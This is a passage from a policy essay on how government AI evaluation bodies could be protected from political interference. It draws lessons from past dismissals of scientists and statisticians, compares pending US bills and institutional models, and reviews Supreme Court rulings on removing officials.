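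Astin agreed to one more test, which he supervised himself in May 1952. He used a procedure that Ritchie had said was sure to reveal the product's merits, so Ritchie could not easily blame the method afterwards. The bureau again found no benefit. Its scientists thought customers were happy because the instructions also told them to clean the battery's posts, top up the fluid and charge the battery slowly, which can revive a weak battery without any powder. Customers who did everything at once couldn't tell what had worked, but the bureau could compare treated batteries with untreated ones.

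Testers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), however, reported that AD-X2 did revive certain batteries, though an MIT spokesman later disowned that conclusion before Congress. In February 1953 the Post Office relied on the bureau's results to issue a fraud order that stopped Ritchie's company from doing business by mail.

### Astin's dismissal and return

Sinclair Weeks had just become Commerce Secretary under President Dwight Eisenhower, who had promised to reduce government interference in small businesses. Weeks had also chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. He persuaded the postmaster general to suspend the fraud order, and on 24 March his department asked Astin to resign, which he did immediately.

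Weeks complained that the bureau had ignored "the play of the market place". He also considered the bureau his responsibility and thought he was entitled to choose its head. The second argument was reasonable, since new administrations routinely replace agency heads. But Weeks had tied the dismissal to a test result, and scientists took it as a warning that any other test result could also lead to a dismissal.

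Nearly 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to leave, and Schooley says their departure would have doomed several programmes of national and military importance. Physicists who normally avoided politics organised a campaign of letters and telegrams, and a scathing newspaper column on the firing ran in about 300 papers. The bureau's Visiting Committee, a panel that Congress had created to oversee it, demanded that Astin stay while experts investigated. On 17 April Weeks gave way and asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the bureau and its handling of AD-X2. On 21 August he announced that Astin would keep the job. The Academy's reports came out in October and supported the tests and the bureau's conduct.

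The bureau did less well in the argument about batteries. When Astin testified to a Senate committee in June, its Republican members thought that an effect too small to detect in the laboratory might still show up in real cars. The chairman, Edward Thye, could not believe that so many experienced businessmen were wrong about a product they kept buying. Astin replied that a laboratory test was more practical, because testers can control everything except the additive. In its final report, the committee called the question unresolved. The Post Office then dropped the fraud order altogether, saying it couldn't prove that Ritchie had meant to deceive anyone, and Ritchie went on selling AD-X2.

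Martin therefore calls the outcome a political and institutional victory that scientists won by organising, not by the strength of their evidence. Astin stayed until 1969, and Weeks supported the bureau for the rest of his time in office, but the finding had lost its main practical effect.

### A drugs adviser and his council

David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, an expert body that ministers must consult before changing a drug's legal status. The government had recently moved cannabis into a stricter legal class against the council's advice when Nutt said in a lecture that smoking it created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness. On 30 October 2009 the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him, saying he had "lost confidence" in Nutt's advice (Corbyn, 2009, *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*).

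Johnson argued in his defence that nobody can advise the government and campaign against its policy at the same time. Nutt had both reported a finding and criticised the decision ministers based on it. But his estimate of the risk was itself a criticism, because anyone who heard that cannabis was less harmful than its legal class implied would conclude that the class was wrong, even if Nutt had not said so. An AI evaluator who reports that a model is safer than a minister has claimed would have the same problem.

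Five of the council's other 30 members left in protest, but Nutt did not return. Scientists led by the charity Sense about Science drafted principles to protect advisers, and the government published its own version for consultation in December 2009 (British Ecological Society, *Principles on Scientific Advice to Government Published*). According to a Times report, reposted by the Media Awareness Project as *Science Advisers Given Right To Dissent* (2009), the government's draft accepted that advisers could disagree with policy in public, but expected them to work towards a "shared position" with ministers and avoid "undermining mutual trust". Having to work towards a shared position makes it harder for advisers to report unwelcome findings.

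The final version, in March 2010, dropped the shared position but kept the line about trust. Nutt told the Science Media Centre that trust goes both ways and that ministers had broken the principle themselves with their statements on cannabis and ecstasy. Earlier rules on scientific evidence hadn't protected Nutt. The government had rewritten those rules because ministers had discounted expert advice about BSE, or mad cow disease, according to *Clashes between the government and its expert advisers*, an article in the BMJ.

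The council does not seem to have become timid. It advised against banning khat, a mild stimulant, in 2013 and against putting laughing gas under the main drugs law in 2023. Ministers publicly overruled it both times, which is how a government should handle advice it doesn't want to follow. In January 2010, Nutt founded the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs with help from the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, whose *Warning* describes a body that would give the public clear, independent information about the science. He could do this because he was an unpaid adviser with a university post, and because the work required only published studies and expert judgement, whereas a dismissed AI tester would lose access to the models.

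### The Greek deficit

Andreas Georgiou, a statistician from the International Monetary Fund, took over Greece's new statistics agency, ELSTAT, in August 2010. Greece had misreported its finances for years, and its creditors wanted figures they could believe. That November ELSTAT put the 2009 government deficit at 15.4% of GDP, up from an earlier estimate of 13.6%. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, accepted the new figure. Greek politicians then accused Georgiou of inflating it and thereby causing the austerity that followed.

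The accusation is wrong about the order of events, because Greece had asked for a bailout in April 2010, months before Georgiou arrived. It still kept him in court for 15 years. Prosecutors began to investigate in 2011 and brought charges in 2013. *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (Xafa, 2025) points out that Greek governments and the European institutions had fully validated his data.

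In 2017 a court finally convicted Georgiou on a procedural charge, violating his duty, because he had not let ELSTAT's board vote on the revised figures before he sent them to Eurostat. He received a suspended two-year sentence. European rules make the head of a statistics agency responsible for its methods and releases so that nobody can put the figures to a vote. A separate case concerned "simple slander", which Amstat News (2023), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, explains as making true statements that damage somebody's reputation.

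The European Court of Human Rights ruled in March 2023 that Greece had denied him a fair trial, and the Greek Supreme Court annulled the slander ruling that May. He then asked for the remaining conviction to be reopened, and the Supreme Court annulled it in 2026, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l'uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported that September. *Ο εφιάλτης* ("The Nightmare"), an editorial in the newspaper Ta Nea, blames both parties that governed Greece during the case for making him a scapegoat.

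The deficit figure stood throughout. The International Association for Official Statistics (2023) notes that reviewers repeatedly validated it against European and international standards, and about 80 former heads of statistical agencies signed a statement of concern about Georgiou's treatment. Eurostat's approval protected the figure because no Greek minister could withdraw that approval. It did very little to protect Georgiou, who served out his five-year term and then spent another 11 years defending himself, as any statistician considering such a job could see.

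### The jobs report

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by 258,000 in total. President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He said the numbers were rigged to make him look bad, but offered no evidence.

Such revisions are a normal part of the method. The bureau surveys about 121,000 employers, publishes a first estimate from the replies it has, and updates it over the next two months as late replies come in. The downward revisions that August were unusually large, and economists were already worried about falling response rates, so a president could fairly have asked for a better survey. But the commissioner does not calculate the figures and sees them only once the staff have finished. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same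 job in his first term, called the firing groundless.

McEntarfer's deputy, a career official, took over, and the figures stayed weak. In September the bureau reported only 22,000 new jobs for August and revised its June figure to a loss. In February 2026, after its yearly check against tax records from nearly all employers, it cut its estimate of 2025 job growth from 584,000 to 181,000. That cut strongly suggests that staff were not altering the numbers to please the president.

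Trump's first choice for permanent successor was E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had suggested suspending the monthly report. The White House withdrew his nomination in September 2025 after economists of both parties objected, and in January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist from the bureau. The firing therefore seems to have changed the bureau's leadership without changing its results. Slower damage, such as experienced staff leaving or nobody proposing an awkward new survey, would not yet show up in the figures.

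### The vaccine committee and the CDC

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should get, and its votes affect what insurers must pay for. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 of its members. He said that conflicts of interest had damaged public trust and that only replacing the whole committee would restore it. Two days later he named eight new members, several of whom were known critics of vaccines or of the government's Covid policy.

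The new committee met that same month and voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative that vaccine opponents blame for autism. Before the meeting, CDC staff had posted a paper that found no such link, but it disappeared from the website before the vote. One of the new members, Robert Malone, said he understood that Kennedy's office had not authorised the paper. In December the committee voted 8–3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B shot at birth for every baby, which had been standard advice since 1991.

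Susan Monarez, the CDC's director, lost her job in August 2025, less than a month after she took office. She told a Senate committee under oath that Kennedy had wanted her to dismiss senior scientists without cause and to promise to approve whatever the new members recommended. Kennedy denied demanding the promise. Several of the agency's leading scientists resigned in protest, and hundreds of staff came out of its headquarters to applaud them as they left. Monarez did not get her job back. Kennedy's deputy, Jim O'Neill, became acting director and approved the hepatitis B change. In November the CDC rewrote its web page on autism to describe the statement that vaccines do not cause it as "not an evidence-based claim".

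The most effective resistance so far has come from outside the agency. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule and sued, and groups of states began issuing joint advice. In March 2026 a federal judge put the new members' appointments and their votes on hold while the lawsuit continued.

### An agency without a budget

Congress can also close an agency without dismissing anyone in particular. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain scientific questions to its members. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the office. It produced about 750 studies, some of which annoyed powerful people. In 1984 an office paper concluded that there was only a remote prospect of building the near-perfect missile defence in space that President Ronald Reagan wanted. Defence officials demanded that the office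 withdraw the paper, and it refused.

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut spending, starting with Congress's own. They stopped funding the office, which cost about $22 million a year, and it closed in September 1995. Critics said its reports took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere, while its defenders suspected the closure was revenge for the missile studies. Both motives may have played a part, and members of Congress didn't have to give their reasons when they voted on the budget.

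Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so the office still exists on paper, with a mandate and a bipartisan board. Attempts to fund it again have failed. Lawmakers went about seven years without a direct replacement, until the Government Accountability Office started producing technology assessments in 2002.

### Which findings changed?

| Case | Did the person or body return? | Findings afterwards | Who took over |
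|---|---|---|---|
| Astin, 1953 | Yes | The test result stood, but the fraud order did not | Nobody; Astin stayed until 1969 |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1995 | No | None | Another agency took up similar work in 2002 |
| Nutt, 2009 | No | The council kept giving unwelcome advice | Another scientist |
| Georgiou, prosecuted from 2013 | Served his full term; last conviction annulled in 2026 | The deficit figure stood | A new head, after his term ended |
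| McEntarfer, 2025 | No | Job figures stayed weak | Her deputy, a career official |
| Vaccine advisers, 2025 | No | Recommendations changed within weeks | Members chosen by Kennedy |
| Monarez, 2025 | No | The CDC adopted the committee's changes | Kennedy's deputy |

Reinstating a dismissed official and keeping the findings honest are fairly separate problems. McEntarfer's dismissal barely affected the jobs figures, because hundreds of people produce them by a published routine and the commissioner is involved only at the end. The vaccine committee's 17 members voted on what the evidence meant, so Kennedy could change the recommendations by replacing the members. Once Monarez had gone, he also controlled the level above the committee.

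AI evaluation resembles the jobs survey when it involves running a fixed set of hacking exercises, because a new director couldn't easily alter the score without the testers noticing. Deciding which risks to study, or whether a result is alarming, is closer to a committee's judgement. The evaluation bodies are also small and their methods change with every generation of models, so they have fewer established routines to continue when their leaders change. The US center has published too few scores since Burns and Fall left to tell whether their departures affected its results.

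### What saved Astin

The outside review helped Astin mainly by giving him time. He kept his office while the protest grew, and the review gave Weeks a respectable way to change his mind. Weeks announced his decision about two months before the Academy published its reports, so the reports can't have caused it. Schooley thinks the findings of a panel under the Visiting Committee also influenced him, however. Having the Visiting Committee already in place helped, because nobody had to persuade Weeks to create one.

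Federal law still provides for a visiting committee at NIST, so the US center has a version of this protection, though the committee covers all of NIST. The UK institute has no equivalent in law. Reviewers would also have a harder job than in 1953, because they may need a developer's permission to test an AI model, whereas they could obtain AD-X2 and some batteries on their own.

The staff's threat to leave probably did more. AI testers could credibly make the same threat, since AI companies would hire many of them and pay them more. But the threat only works on a superior who wants the staff to stay. Weeks needed the bureau's military work. Kennedy wanted some of the CDC's senior scientists gone, so their resignations put little pressure on him. Five members of Nutt's council resigned without changing Johnson's mind. The UK institute is in a stronger position here than the US center, because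 Burnham is relying on the institute's staff to draft standards for his international agreement, while the White House has given the main role in classified testing to the NSA.

AD-X2 shows the limits of what is usually thought to be the best defence, a finding that others can repeat. Anyone could buy the powder, but MIT's testers first got a different answer, and the senators still trusted the customers over the laboratory. Replication did convince other scientists, who then put pressure on Weeks. Others can repeat AI evaluators' findings mainly when the model is open-weight. A company could also make much the same argument as Thye, that millions of customers use its model every day and have never seen it attack anything. Astin's reply would still be correct, but it might persuade a committee of politicians no better than it did in 1953.

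Astin's manner also helped. The Visiting Committee had doubts about him at first and considered using the dispute to replace him. He told the senators only what he knew, declined to call Ritchie's customers fools, and seemed so decent that Thye said he would like him as a friend. His predecessor, Edward Condon, was an outspoken liberal, and a congressional committee had driven him from the job in 1951. Martin suspects that the affair might have ended differently under another director. Evaluators who have argued in public about the dangers of AI, or worked for one of its developers, would be easier to attack than Astin was.

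## Would a law, or a different place in government, protect the body?

A statute would stop a minister from abolishing an evaluation body or changing its duties without going back to the legislature. It could also require the body to report to the legislature, set its funding for several years and oblige companies to let it test their models. But a statute that leaves ministers to appoint the director, approve reports and request funding also leaves them most of their means of pressure. Members of Congress have drafted several bills for the US center, and they differ a good deal on these points.

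### The bill that got furthest

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill (H.R. 9363), would establish the center by law inside NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill, which has supporters in both parties. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), still listed no further action in mid-November.

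The bill's strongest protection is that the director would have to evaluate frontier models from the United States as well as from foreign adversaries, so a Commerce Secretary couldn't lawfully limit the center to testing Chinese models. The director could also add any other AI system that seemed relevant.

The center would have to publish its standards and guidelines, after consulting AI developers, but a clause headed "Optional publication" lets the director release evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". This clause offers some protection because it gives the choice to the director and not to the Secretary or the White House. A director ordered to stop publishing could reply that Congress had left the decision to the center. But the Secretary appoints the director, through the head of NIST, and the bill sets no term of office and no grounds for dismissal, so a director who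 gave that reply could be dismissed the same day.

Companies would also have a say in what the center releases, because anything a developer shares with it must stay secret unless the developer consents. The bill doesn't settle whether a test result counts as shared information. The center could argue that it produced the result itself, but a company unhappy with a finding about its unreleased model would probably claim the result is covered, and a cautious government lawyer might not want to contest that.

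The director would have to consult the White House science office, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others when carrying out the center's duties. The director would also be entitled to take part in any AI policy process that the president's office convenes, and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Congress would get a yearly report on the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps. But the Secretary would write that report, so Congress would learn of any change in priorities from the official who made it.

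The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the center's present allocation, but Congress would still have to vote the money each year. The center could hire up to 15 specialists outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, Obernolte proposed raising the funding to $100 million a year and removing the limit on hires. He withdrew both amendments, saying that the right numbers weren't yet clear.

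The law would expire five years after it took effect. An expiry date makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, but it would also let a future government end the center's legal protection by doing nothing. As the date approached, the center would have a reason to avoid displeasing the legislators whose votes it needed for renewal.

Finally, the Secretary may study whether to move the center to another part of the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency within the department. The study need not consider moving the center outside the department.

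### The rival texts

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already circulated a broader discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would authorise much more money, $100 million a year for three years, let the center keep unspent funds, and remove the limit on specialist hires. It would also require developers to report serious safety incidents to the center within 15 days, information they now share voluntarily.

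The draft protects evaluation methods less than it appears to, though, because the director must develop them in consultation with the White House science office and several departments. It is sensible to consult the Energy Department about a nuclear-related test, but consulting a political adviser about how many attempts a model gets would let that adviser influence the result before anyone had run the test.

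The sponsors later introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, which Obernolte's office announced on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Secretary would appoint this official, who would license private auditors. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House energy and commerce committee.

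The *American Leadership in AI Act* (H.R. 8516, 2026) is an earlier U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Obernolte. It lists testing among the things the center "may" do, so a director could legally do none. But it is the only one of the three texts with a scientific integrity clause for the center, which would let staff, outside researchers and members of the public report violations confidentially and anonymously. The clause relies on a 2007 law meant to prevent the suppression or distortion of federal research. Under that law, the White House science office writes the governing principles, which is awkward because the office's head reportedly helps to manage the center.

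| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft | H.R. 8516 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center's director | Appointed by the Commerce Secretary through the head of NIST | Appointed by the Commerce Secretary | The head of NIST or a designee |
| Publishing evaluations | Director may publish | No duty to publish individual results | No duty to publish |
| Authorised funding | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | $10 million for 2027 only |
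| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Expiry | After five years | After three years | After six years |
| Latest recorded step | Committee approval, 25 June 2026 | Partly reintroduced as the FRONTIER Act, 23 July 2026 | Referred to seven House committees, 27 April 2026 |

A bipartisan Senate bill would also authorise the center at NIST. Senator Todd Young's office announced it in February in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026).

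### Would these texts have changed 2026?

None of these proposals would have kept Collin Burns in his job. Under H.R. 9363 or the draft, the Secretary could have replaced him just as quickly. Under H.R. 8516, the head of NIST would have chosen him, so the White House would have had to pressure one more official.

None of them would have clearly prohibited the June halt on public reports either. H.R. 9363 would have made the halt more awkward, since officials would have had to overrule a decision Congress had given to the director. H.R. 8516 would have given staff a safer way to complain. But the hurricane case showed that an agency's integrity policy may not cover officials above the agency, and the reported order came from outside NIST.

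H.R. 9363 and the draft might have had more effect on the summer's policy decisions. The director's right to join AI policy discussions could have let the center take part in the dispute over export controls. That right might not have covered the classified testing system under Executive Order 14409, because Trump gave that work to three departments and could have argued that his own office wasn't convening it.

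None of the three texts would have stopped the informal reporting to the White House. H.R. 9363 places the center in NIST, so a president could not formally transfer it without Congress, but its staff could still work down the hall from Michael Kratsios and take his calls. The bills would therefore have protected the center's existence better than its leadership or its reports, although only its leadership and reports were under attack in 2026.

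### Separating promotion from assessment

The Commerce Department's job is to help American companies sell their products, so a test that makes an American model look dangerous is inconvenient for the department. Congress faced a similar conflict in nuclear power. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian reactors and judged whether they were safe. In 1964 it asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to update a 1957 estimate that the worst possible reactor accident would kill 3,400 people. The new calculations ran as high as 45,000 deaths, partly because reactors had become much larger. The commission did not release them until 1973, under threat of a lawsuit.

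In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and responsibility for research and promotion to a separate energy agency. The regulator soon published a large study of reactor risk that its predecessor had started, with a reassuring summary that compared the danger of a reactor accident to that of a meteor strike. Outside reviewers said the summary described the study poorly, and in January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of it. Although this took more than three years, the regulator did it publicly, whereas the old commission had withheld an alarming finding.

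Other things had changed in those years, including stronger freedom-of-information rules after Watergate, so the split doesn't explain all of the improvement. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced how the agency regulated. Most of the agency's first staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission. Moving the US center out of Commerce would likewise move the same people, with the same habits and contacts.

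Accident investigation went through a similar separation. The National Transportation Safety Board opened in 1967 inside the new Transportation Department. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario, and within weeks the board recommended changes to the door. The Federal Aviation Administration belonged to the same department and had a duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it. It settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

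Congress made the board fully independent the following year, reasoning that investigators might have to criticise the department. Yet the board had reached a correct finding on the DC-10 while still inside the department. The problem was that the regulator did not act on it. Congress partly addressed this by requiring the Transportation Secretary to respond in writing to the board's recommendations within 90 days. A similar rule for AI findings would leave the decision with ministers but make it harder for them to ignore the testers.

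### Five possible homes

The bills mostly assume that the center will stay in Commerce. There are at least four alternatives, each with a working example outside AI.

| Home | Who chooses the head | Who controls the money | Access to government secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A department that promotes the industry, as now | The department | The department and Congress | Good, if other agencies cooperate |
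| A standalone agency, like the accident board | The president, with Senate consent | Congress, after a White House budget request | By arrangement |
| Congress's audit office | The president, usually from a list by congressional leaders | Congress | A legal right, with exceptions and disputes |
| A contract research center | The contractor | The sponsoring department | Good, if the sponsor grants it |
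| A body like Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility | The finance minister, with a parliamentary committee's consent | The finance ministry | A legal right to the information it needs |

A standalone agency would free the testers from a Commerce Secretary's daily instructions. The accident board, for example, has five members with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three can belong to one party. It also sends its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, so officials can't quietly cut the request first. The Supreme Court's 2026 decisions on dismissal determine how far fixed terms still protect members from a president. Progressives in Congress want a new cabinet department for AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A department would have more money and influence than a standalone agency, but a political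 appointee would run it.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, is harder for a president to control. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. No White House official could have ordered the office to pause its reports. However, it would have to build a laboratory almost from scratch. Its legal powers are also limited. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that its head cannot exercise executive powers, because Congress controls their removal. The office could therefore publish a finding but probably couldn't order a company to delay a model, which a strong tester might need to do.

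Congress can also put pressure on its own office. In 2025, House Republicans proposed cutting the Government Accountability Office's budget by about half, although the final law kept its funding flat. Such proposals sometimes pass, as when Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment.

The option with the most detailed plan for AI is a federally funded research and development center, which a university or nonprofit runs for the government under a long-term contract. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory is one. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes one for Commerce, which the existing center would help oversee. Its main argument is that a contractor could hire more easily by paying more and offering staff the freedom to publish. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap on most government salaries,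 and senior researchers at least five times as much. A small version would employ dozens of researchers and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year.

The experts the Federation cites think that such centers work best when the sponsor decides what to study and the laboratory decides how. That division would protect the method and probably the wording of results. But the department would still choose the subject, and the LSE survey found that subject choice had the clearest link with favourable reports. The department would also decide whether to renew the contract, and the clearance problem would return if the contract required its approval before publication. Setting up a new center takes around 18 months, during which companies would release several generations of models.

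Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility may be the closest model for a body whose findings embarrass ministers. It forecasts the economy and the public finances, which the Treasury used to do. A 2011 law gives it complete discretion over how it does this work, and a right to any government information it reasonably needs. The chancellor, Britain's finance minister, can't appoint or dismiss its head without the consent of a committee of MPs. The office isn't allowed to assess policies that the government hasn't adopted, which helps keep its forecasts separate from political argument. It publishes a log of its contacts with ministers, a practice any evaluation body could adopt without a new law.

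In September 2022 Chancellor Kwasi Kwarteng announced large tax cuts without asking the office for a forecast, though it had offered to produce one. Government borrowing costs jumped, and Kwarteng lost his job within weeks. Parliament addressed this in 2024 with a law that lets the office start its own assessment if ministers announce major measures without requesting one.

A statute for the UK institute could work the same way. It could require a public assessment of every major model by a set date and let the institute start work without a minister's request. But investors punished Kwarteng within days because they feared for their money. Investors don't react like that to a missing AI evaluation, so the statute would need to set firmer duties than the budget office had in 2022.

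### Money

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the US center received $10 million in each of the past three fiscal years. The models it tests became far more capable over that time, so the center fell behind even without a budget cut. Kratsios told a House committee in July that it "can certainly benefit from more resources".

Multi-year funding makes a sudden cut harder. The Great American draft would let the center keep unspent money, so it could survive one budget that cut its funding if it had saved enough. Congress would still have to provide the money first, and three years is shorter than a presidential term.

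The draft also lets the center charge large developers and licensed auditors for its costs and spend the fees without a further vote. A compulsory fee still makes the center depend on companies for money, but it is safer than a voluntary one because a company that dislikes a finding can't refuse to pay. The director would set the fees through a public rule, which leaves less room for private bargaining.

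Fees do little to protect a body if the government controls the person who collects them. Congress lets the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices American lenders, draw its money from the Federal Reserve so that it doesn't depend on yearly votes. That didn't stop Trump's acting director, Russell Vought, from telling the Federal Reserve in February 2025 that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

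### A duty to give access

When testers need companies' consent, a minister can cut off their access without giving any order. None of the three main texts changes this for the US center, and H.R. 8516 specifies that nothing in its section on the center requires a company to share data.

Accident investigators have stronger powers. They can enter a crash site, inspect the wreckage and subpoena documents. In exchange, the law keeps their reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to resist. An equivalent AI law could let testers demand an unreleased model with its filters off. It could also protect the company's trade secrets without letting the company veto the finding.

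Some lawmakers have proposed compulsory testing elsewhere in government. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would put a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers could not release a covered model without taking part, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The bill would solve the problem of companies refusing to be tested, but its protection of the testers from politicians would depend on who could open or drop a case. If only the Energy Secretary could demand a model, the Secretary could spare a favoured company by not making the demand. That power would be safer with the head of the testing body.

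A law that requires developers to submit models for testing also needs enough testers to carry it out. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reviews a framework that requires the center to evaluate models before release. A developer could release its model if the center missed its deadline, so a government could let models through untested by keeping the center short of staff. A better rule would extend the deadline when the government has failed to provide the agreed resources, or at least require a public notice that the test was incomplete.

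### The cost of distance

Testers placed further from ministers may have less access to the information they need. The most serious tests concern weapons and hacking, where the best expertise is often classified. Senator Maria Cantwell wants the national laboratories and federal security experts to lead the testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. A more distant body would need their help, and the agencies might be reluctant to share secrets with an organisation that has a duty to publish. American intelligence agencies have long resisted requests from the Government Accountability Office, despite its legal right to federal records.

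A body kept at a distance from political leaders can also lose influence. ABC News reported that some people who spoke about the center's closer ties with the White House thought they could bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding. That is a reasonable argument for an agency that had little say in the summer's decisions. The UK institute seems to benefit from its closeness to the prime minister. But the center has so far published less as it has moved closer to the White House, and a body that can influence ministers only in private is hard for anyone else to check.

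The accident board's record suggests that the trade-off isn't fixed. The board can't order an airline to do anything, yet by its own count recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. It has the advantage of investigating after a crash, when the public wants an explanation and there is physical evidence to examine. AI testers usually warn about something that hasn't happened yet, so they would probably need more help from the law to be heard. A guaranteed place in government discussions and a deadline for ministers to reply would provide some of that help without putting the testers under a minister's control.

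## Can job protection keep leaders and staff from being pushed out?

The bills for the US center would leave its director as easy to dismiss as Collin Burns was. For more than a century, Congress has passed other laws that limit the grounds for dismissing officials, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the best-known of those limits. Ordinary testers have separate protections, which the Trump administration has also weakened.

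### Terms, causes and boards

The simplest protection is a fixed term that runs past the next election, but it does little if the president can remove the official at any time. Trump fired Erika McEntarfer over the jobs figures partway through her four-year term.

For-cause protection lets a president dismiss an official only for specific reasons, which in American law are usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". An unwelcome finding is not one of them. An official who thinks the reason given is a pretext can challenge the dismissal in court.

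A board with several members and staggered terms slows a takeover further, as long as the president can't fire the members. If five members serve five years each, one seat opens every year, and a new president can appoint a majority by the third year. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has seven governors who serve 14 years each. One seat opens every two years, so appointing a majority takes eight years. Whatever the size of the board, appointing a majority takes a little over half the length of a term, so long terms protect a board better than extra seats do.

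### The end of Humphrey's Executor

Until 2026, that assumption rested on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving a cause. The Court ruled unanimously that Congress could forbid this, because the commission's work was more like a court's or a legislature's than the executive's. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same model.

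In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six of the nine justices that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be free to remove anyone who uses it on his behalf. That principle covers the FTC's members because the agency writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The majority also overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

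Roberts argued that voters who dislike how an agency uses its power can hold the president accountable only if the president controls the agency. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that other safeguards fail once members lose their job protection. A president can get around a rule that reserves seats for both parties by firing the other party's members. Roberts's argument is stronger for an agency that can fine a company than for one that only reports test results, since reporting a result doesn't force anyone to act.

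### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Supreme Court protected one institution, the Federal Reserve. In August 2025 Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whose term runs to 2038, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices upheld the governors' for-cause protection and let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued. They held that before firing her, Trump had to explain the evidence against her and give her a chance to respond, which could be in writing. They didn't decide whether he had good cause.

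The majority also explained why a threat of dismissal can matter even if nobody carries it out. If any past misstep could be a pretext for firing a governor, he would know it, and this "would surely weigh on him as he decided what to say". Neil Jacobs described the same pressure after the hurricane statement.

An AI evaluator probably couldn't use this exception, because it rests on history. The justices relied on two national banks, chartered in 1791 and 1816, that presidents did not fully control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests the Court might look for similar founding-era precedents when other officials claim protection. The closest parallel for a government tester may be the Mint Board of 1792, which checked that the country's coins contained enough gold and silver. Roberts concluded in *Slaughter*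 that the president could remove that board's members at will.

### A body that only tests and reports

*Slaughter* left room for job protection at some other bodies. The president need not control an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", and Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work. Roberts cited a 1976 case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may do no more than help Congress make laws.

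An AI evaluator could be designed to fit that description. It would test models and report to Congress, but have no power to write binding rules, punish companies or sue them. Congress could then argue that it may give the evaluator's head a fixed term and protection from being fired without cause.

Parts of the opinion also support the opposite conclusion. Roberts described investigative powers as typically executive, and wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. Testing a company's model under a statute might count as executive power, especially if the company had no right to refuse.

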